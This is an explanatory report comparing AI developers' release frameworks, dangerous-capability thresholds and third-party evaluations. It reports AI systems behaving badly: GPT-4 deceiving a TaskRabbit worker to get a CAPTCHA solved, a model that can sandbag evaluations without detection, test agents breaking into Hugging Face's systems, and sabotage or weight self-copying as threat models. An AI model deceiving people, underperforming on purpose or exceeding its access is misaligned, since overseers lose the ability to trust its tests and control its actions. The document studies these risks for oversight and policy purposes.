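# Third-Party Dangerous-Capability Evaluations in AI Developers' Release Decisions

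## What are release frameworks, dangerous-capability evaluations and third-party evaluators?

A release framework is an AI developer's written policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it must do before releasing a model that has them. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, and California law now requires large developers to have one.

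Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers run many of these tests themselves. They also give access to third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its written risk assessment. The evaluators may be nonprofits, businesses or government bodies. The developer receives the findings and makes the release decision itself.

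### From threat model to release decision

The frameworks differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve of them. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models. Nine define capability thresholds, and nine, though not all the same ones, name conditions under which they would call off a release. In the fuller frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company starts with a threat model and sets a capability threshold based on it. After testing, the company makes a formal judgment, then decides on safeguards and whether to release the model. A simplified biological case shows how this works.

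A threat model describes who might do harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they currently face. For example, a developer might worry about a person with a couple of years of undergraduate biology who wants to start an epidemic with a known pathogen. This person can find papers and textbooks but lacks the practical knowledge that lets an experienced scientist see why an experiment failed and fix it.

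The developer next defines a capability threshold, which is how able a model would have to be to remove the obstacle. Here the threshold might be that the model gives significant help to a person with basic training who is trying to make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) both contain a threshold close to this one, though the differences in wording matter.

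Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers test parts of it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a "bottleneck assessment", in which experts identify the steps that hold amateurs back and testers then examine the model on those steps, for instance with questions about laboratory protocols. Companies usually combine several methods. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR, Anthropic ran trials with novices, tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.

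The company then makes a threshold determination, its formal judgment of whether the model has reached a threshold. Test scores are not always enough to decide this. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

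A company can also act before it is sure that a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

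Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. In the biological case, they would include classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They would also include access controls that let vetted scientists past those filters. Anthropic lists both for its own threshold of this kind, along with rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters. The company must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters.

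The last step is the release decision. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which then decides. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI may still deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next threshold, "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development.

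### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from "alignment evaluations", which measure its propensity to use its abilities for harm. For example, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) includes a model's ability to copy its own weights onto a new server among dangerous abilities. A capability test can show that a model is able to do this when told to, but finding out whether it would do so unasked requires a separate test of its propensity.

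Safeguards need separate tests from capabilities. Testers leave the filters on and try to get dangerous answers past them, as an attacker would. In its first framework, the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI (2023) planned to run the same evaluations on versions of a model with and without safeguards, and to record a risk level for each.

The importance of each kind of evidence depends on how capable the model is. If the model cannot help the amateur biologist, its willingness to help and the reliability of the filters hardly matter. Once it can help, the company needs other evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic expects the same shift for sabotage by AI systems. It expects that an argument for safety may at first rely heavily on what the models cannot do, and later has to draw on monitoring, restrictions on the models' use and evidence about their propensity to deceive.

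A model may fail a capability test because the testers did not try hard enough to bring out its abilities. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. In its beta framework, OpenAI committed to testing models with tailored prompts, and to testing versions fine-tuned (trained further) for the particular kind of misuse, in order to approximate the worst case. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or sampling many answers and keeping the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. Still, a low score is weak evidence of what a model cannot do unless one knows what the testers tried.

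Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Researchers can measure uplift directly by running a trial in which two groups attempt the same task, only one of them with the model, and comparing the results.

The measured uplift depends on what the comparison group may use. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework compares the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. For one of its biological thresholds, Anthropic's version 3.4 uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. Fixing the year matters because, if the baseline moved forward with the technology, a company could release a series of models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, and find no significant uplift at any step.

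### Origins, 2023 to 2024

Outside testing for these dangers before release became widely known with GPT-4. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, access to several versions of the model before its launch in March 2023. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) calls this set of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation.

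In one famous episode, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. ARC nevertheless found, from preliminary experiments, that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. ARC described its work on GPT-4 and on Anthropic's Claude in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts*, published on 17 March 2023.

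That finding rested on limited access, as OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* quotes the passage, in which OpenAI explained that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that the public would use, which was better at problem-solving. OpenAI said ARC would have to test that version and do its own fine-tuning to reach a reliable judgment about the launched model. ARC's evaluation team later became METR.

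Frameworks followed within months. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. OpenAI published its beta Preparedness Framework on 18 December. It rated models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories, one of which, persuasion, is no longer tracked in version 2. Only models that scored "medium" or lower with safeguards in place could be released to the public, and only those that scored "high" or lower could be developed further.

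At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such protocols, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Some of the early commitments have not lasted. In version 3.0 of its framework, released in February 2026, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In version 3.4 it still declines to commit unilaterally to those recommendations, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated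 from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

### The outside evaluators

Outside testing has grown from one small team in 2023 into a modest field. Six organisations give an idea of its range:

- METR (pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer, can do without help. More recently it has also studied whether they take actions no human intended.
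- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people they work for or pursue hidden goals.
- SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that tests whether models have the laboratory know-how that a maker of biological weapons would need.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and cyberattack, and tries to break their safeguards.
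- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks to national security.
- Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

Developers use third-party evaluators for several purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some evaluators check the developer's own work, by re-running a test or by confirming that it measures what it is meant to. A test of knowledge about pathogens, for example, may turn out to measure general microbiology. Others study the same question with their own methods, or supply expertise or staff that the company lacks. Only evaluators who choose their own methods have much freedom to find what the company did not think to look for. The Forum, which represents the companies under assessment, holds that outside assessment complements internal work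 and does not replace it. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

### Evaluators and auditors

Press reports and companies sometimes describe this work as auditing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which METR posted by the end of May 2024, says that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Those projects were informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform the decision to deploy, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires.

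Auditors differ from evaluators mostly in scope and standing. An evaluator can answer a narrow question about a model, such as whether it can replicate itself, and leave the company to decide what to do about the answer. An auditor checks the company's claims and conduct against a standard, on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, proposes that auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. These audits would cover more than any test of a model can, including models that a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

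They also propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, formerly headed policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits. In January, he told Fortune (2026) of AI companies, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

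METR once argued for something stronger than either role. It wrote on an early version of its website that where an AI system brings a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". Under the companies' frameworks, that decision does lie largely with the company. METR's work has nonetheless moved somewhat towards auditing. In 2026 it published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and of one section of the company's February Risk Report, a periodic document in which Anthropic presents its arguments about the dangers of its models. In both reviews, METR publicly assessed Anthropic's reasoning, which it had no right to do in 2023.

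## What capability thresholds do the frameworks set?

OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for many of the same capabilities, but reaching a threshold no longer has the same kind of consequence at both companies. When an OpenAI model reaches one, the company's policy requires certain safeguards before release and, at the highest level, before further development. Anthropic's policy worked in much the same way until February 2026. Its thresholds now mark where Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take stronger precautions. The policy also describes the more modest measures Anthropic plans to take by itself.

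### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High significantly increases an existing risk, while one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of threat.

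In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help with known weapons that they could not get from the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to pathogens in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's most serious class. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention, even if the threat is a known, regulated pathogen.

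In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. To reach Critical, a model must find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal.

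For self-improvement, High means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, relative to their work in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would accept a superhuman research-scientist agent as an early sign of this, and a sustained increase in the speed of progress as a later one. Generational improvements, such as the step from o1 to o3, would have to take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months.

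At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls in all three categories, such as strict limits on access to the model and round-the-clock monitoring for intrusions. For biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before external release. For cybersecurity, it further requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, because a model that can hack and act alone for long periods might get around the monitoring OpenAI relies on to catch every other danger. For self-improvement, OpenAI requires only the security controls and treats the High level mostly as a warning to have its safety research well advanced before a model reaches Critical.

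OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its appendix of possible measures is explicitly not a checklist. In the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the outside critic ailabwatch judged version 2 better organised than its predecessor and credited it with addressing misalignment during internal use. The critic also complained that the safeguard sections specify no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about the text, since two honest reviewers could agree on everything a filter does and still disagree on whether it is sufficient.

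For Critical models in all three categories, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, the company had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

OpenAI had not yet updated its framework when it concluded in August 2026 that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework and described what it had done in the meantime. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures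 were only partly a response to Astra. The two-week pause followed a recent incident in which agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In its 1 September announcement, it said that safeguards at this level must protect against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and released the model two days later. Whether this counts as the halt that version 2 prescribes depends on whether one accepts the August controls as a Critical standard. OpenAI was still working out that standard when it already had the model.

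The determination also required some judgment. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples came from browsers and an operating system. The company interpreted the wording strictly, somewhat to its own disadvantage.

### What OpenAI tracks and what it leaves out

A danger must meet five criteria before OpenAI sets thresholds for it:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm.
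- **Measurable:** tests exist, or someone can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the scale of deaths or damage in OpenAI's definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it is under way.

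Explosions and epidemics meet the last criterion more easily than slow damage does. OpenAI removed persuasion, a category in the beta framework, from the revised version, arguing that the problem mostly needs society-wide solutions and does not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a response from society does not excuse the company from making its own. He pointed to OpenAI's earlier Critical level for persuasion, which described content powerful enough to make almost anyone act against their interests. Such an ability seems clearly severe, though it may well be impossible to measure.

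The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document that includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks it covers. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, which remains the company's own account of how it handles the most serious dangers.

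Version 2 also lists five "research categories" that have no High or Critical levels: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Some are research categories because OpenAI does not yet have a mature account of how they would cause harm. Studying the nuclear category properly would require classified information. Others are not harmful in themselves but could defeat the safeguards against other harms.

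OpenAI does plan responses to them. If a model might be sandbagging, for example, testers should find a way to bring out its real ability or else assume a cautious upper bound. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI did not find it more inclined than its predecessor to break safety restrictions unprompted. Still, this ability already matters for threshold determinations, because a model that has it can make the tests they depend on unreliable.

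### When a rival releases first

Under version 2, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can then go to the competitor, so strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm.

OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the competitor's release has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to back this up. OpenAI presents that last condition as a guard against a race to the bottom.

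Requiring OpenAI to be more careful than a careless competitor is a weak guard on its own, and if several developers adopted the same rule, each could move to just above the least careful of them. The condition about overall risk is stronger, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that version 2 appeared shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Competitors would affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

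### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter sets of safeguards if its models exceeded certain levels of ability. It called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL), and in version 1 it also used the term for the models themselves. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic used the term only for safeguards and defined separate "Capability Thresholds" to determine when each set became necessary.

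Version 2.0 also stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously, which ARC had looked for in GPT-4, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The ability became a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because Anthropic had decided that the levels it originally had in mind did not justify ASL-3. A new threshold for AI research replaced it.

By version 2.2, of May 2025, there were four thresholds. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

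- **CBRN-3:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. This required the ASL-3 standards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states.
- **CBRN-4:** the model can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected this to require ASL-4 and promised details later.
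- **AI R&D-4:** the model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.
- **AI R&D-5:** the model can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power in AI training. This required at least ASL-4 security, enough to stop thieves working for a state.

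If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The company first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks and promised only to keep assessing them, saying that the same abilities might help defenders and that the right level of protection was not yet clear. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 covers cyberattacks either, which is the clearest difference from OpenAI's list.

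### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective 24 February 2026, replaced the required safeguards with two columns, one for the company's own plans and one for its recommendations to the industry. The levels remain only as names for existing protections. Under most of the recommendations, developers would give a "strong argument" that a given kind of person or AI system will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for models not yet built. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

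The threshold for known weapons is the one that most resembles its predecessor, CBRN-3. It no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and the chemical or biological weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's own commitment for this threshold nearly matches its recommendation to the industry. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects this to satisfy the recommendation.

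The frameworks differ on the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic reworded in version 3.3, dated 26 May. A model now reaches this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Several footnotes specify that the user is a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19.

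Anthropic recommends that, once a model reaches this point, companies across the industry have protections that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past. That probably means about level 4 on a five-level security scale by the research organisation RAND, whose top level is meant for the most capable state attackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses, work on the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers. These steps are useful, but they don't require Anthropic to have the recommended security before it releases the model.

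A third threshold covers AI systems with enough access, and enough trust from people, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic commits to reporting on the risk and expects to meet the industry standard, but does not guarantee that it will.

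### The AI research threshold

The fourth threshold, for automated research, has been the hardest to define. In version 3.0, a model would have crossed it by being able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI's abilities were improving twice as fast or only that each researcher was getting twice as much done. In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress in abilities.

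The two can differ widely, since doubling research effort need not double progress. In Anthropic's example of the stricter meaning, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the effective scale must grow 9 × 9 = 81 times.

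OpenAI's late sign of Critical self-improvement is even more demanding. It requires progress at five times the 2024 pace. Five years of progress in one, at the rate Anthropic treats as normal, would multiply the effective scale by 9⁵, or about 59,000. The comparison is rough because the companies define progress differently and OpenAI's pace has to last only several months, but it suggests that Anthropic's threshold would be reached first.

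Anthropic rewrote the test again in version 3.4. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before such help. For this second test, it must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, so that progress will probably speed up further.

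Under the revision, if AI does a great deal of research but the pace of progress stays level because of another constraint, such as a shortage of chips, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed just because progress might be far faster than it would be without AI. Nothing in that case suggests that a runaway acceleration has begun, and the threshold's stated aim is to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". AI could also take over a large share of research without crossing the threshold, provided it did not replace the whole staff. Crossing the threshold can make outside review of a Risk Report compulsory and activates Anthropic's promises about competitors.

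### The two policies compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have different procedures for changing their policies. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose the board.

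| | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds |
| Consequence | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat unaided | Substitutes for a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
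| Consequence | Halt development until safeguards for this level exist | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over more uses; advice to policymakers |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a goal alone | No threshold |
| Consequence | High: security controls, plus safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Critical: halt, as above | None |
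| AI research | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the rate of progress |
| Consequence | High: security controls. Critical: halt, as above | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, alignment assessments, Risk Reports with external review |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No threshold; related abilities are research categories | Enough access, trust and ability to make catastrophic sabotage plausible |
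| Consequence | Safeguards must hold up against any such ability in a High or Critical model | Report abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Who may change the policy | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board may reverse | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to safeguards. Its third version, from September 2025, includes a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its own, considered persuasion too poorly understood to make a commitment about it.

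### Did version 3 weaken Anthropic's commitments?

Anthropic acknowledges changing the central promise of its policy. Under version 2.2, it had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It now declines to follow its own recommendations unilaterally. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public plan for improving safeguards, but Anthropic says the goals in it are not hard commitments. The company also no longer has to treat a capability threshold as crossed, and upgrade its safeguards, when it is unsure. Instead, it publishes its view of whether it has crossed the threshold and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

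Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they ended. Second, governments had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety in the United States had made little progress. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

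Anthropic had hoped the thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, and their ambiguity explains why they did not. It does not explain why Anthropic should stop binding itself, since the old policy already had a rule for doubtful cases and, by the company's own account, the rule worked. Anthropic's case depends mainly on competition. If one company cannot achieve the safeguards alone, a strict promise obliges it to stop, and Anthropic believes that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. That may be true, but it is a forecast about a situation that Anthropic says has not yet arisen, and the company has a commercial interest in continuing.

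The old promise was also weaker than it sounds. Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4, so nobody could have checked whether it had met that standard, and it could amend the standards it had defined. Version 2.2 of its policy took effect in the same month that the company activated ASL-3, and removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. The argument is reasonable, but the change shows how easily the company could adjust a binding standard shortly before having to meet it.

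Version 3.4 keeps some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions or delay until it can. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" a pause. If its case for going ahead depended heavily on the risks that others were already creating, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, binds the company by default, but a rival's bad conduct can loosen the requirement.

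## How can a test show whether a threshold has been crossed?

Capability thresholds describe real-world harms, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help. Nobody can test for these harms directly, so evaluators use a proxy, a safer task that should indicate whether the model could help cause the harm, such as answering questions about laboratory work or breaking into a simulated network. They then have to argue that the proxy result is good evidence about the harm itself. Showing that a model is below a threshold requires different evidence from showing that it is above.

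### Ruling out and ruling in

To show that a model has not crossed a threshold, testers pick a task that is easier than causing the harm, or a step required to cause it, and show that the model fails. A model that cannot explain why a routine experiment went wrong is unlikely to guide a novice through a much harder one. This argument assumes that the task is in fact easier or required, since a model can fail at a puzzle that no attacker would have to solve. It also assumes that the testers elicited the model's full ability, since a capable model can still fail if it has poor tools or too little time, or if its safety training makes it refuse.

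To show that a model has crossed a threshold, testers show that it succeeds at something close to the real task. Weak elicitation is less of a problem here than when testers try to show that a threshold has not been crossed, because poor tools can hide a success but rarely create one. The argument depends on how closely the test resembles the real task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an attacker must work through in many steps. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. These results show that the model can carry out a long attack on a network of this kind. Whether it could do the same to a bank depends on how closely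 the range resembles a bank's network, including whether anyone is watching for attacks and can respond.

### What thirty failures prove

Suppose an outside team gives a model 30 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. Its success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

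(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095, or about 10%.

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. A model with a higher success rate would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This approximation is slightly too high when the number of attempts is small.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
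|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One success in the 30 attempts would raise the bound to about 15%. It would also show that the model can do the task at all, which usually matters more.

Whether a 10% bound is reassuring depends on the attacker. A model that succeeds one time in 20 would still fail all 30 attempts in about a fifth of such tests. A hacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked can keep trying. If each attempt costs $50, a success costs $1,000 on average. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider this expected cost per success as well as the success rate. In biology, where a single attempt might take weeks of laboratory work, the same success rate would be a much bigger obstacle.

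The calculation also requires independent attempts, and repeated runs of one task are often not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. A team that did the same with five tasks would have 30 attempts, but only five independent results if the model either always succeeded or always failed at each task. The upper bound would then be 45%.

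Weak elicitation is worse, because more attempts do not fix it. Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time with basic tools and 40% of the time with good ones. A team that makes 30 attempts with the basic tools has a 74% chance of seeing them all fail. It would then correctly calculate that the success rate with those tools is under 10%, but an attacker with the good tools would succeed 40% of the time. Another thousand attempts with the basic tools would give a more precise estimate of the 1% rate and no estimate of the 40% rate.

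Test results can vary greatly with the setup. In one AISI cyber range evaluation, according to OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators in this position describe their result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound cannot rule out that the model has crossed a threshold.

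### The time horizon of Mythos Preview

METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. To calculate the horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the model spends on them, and a model with a 16-hour horizon usually finishes a 16-hour task much faster than a person would.

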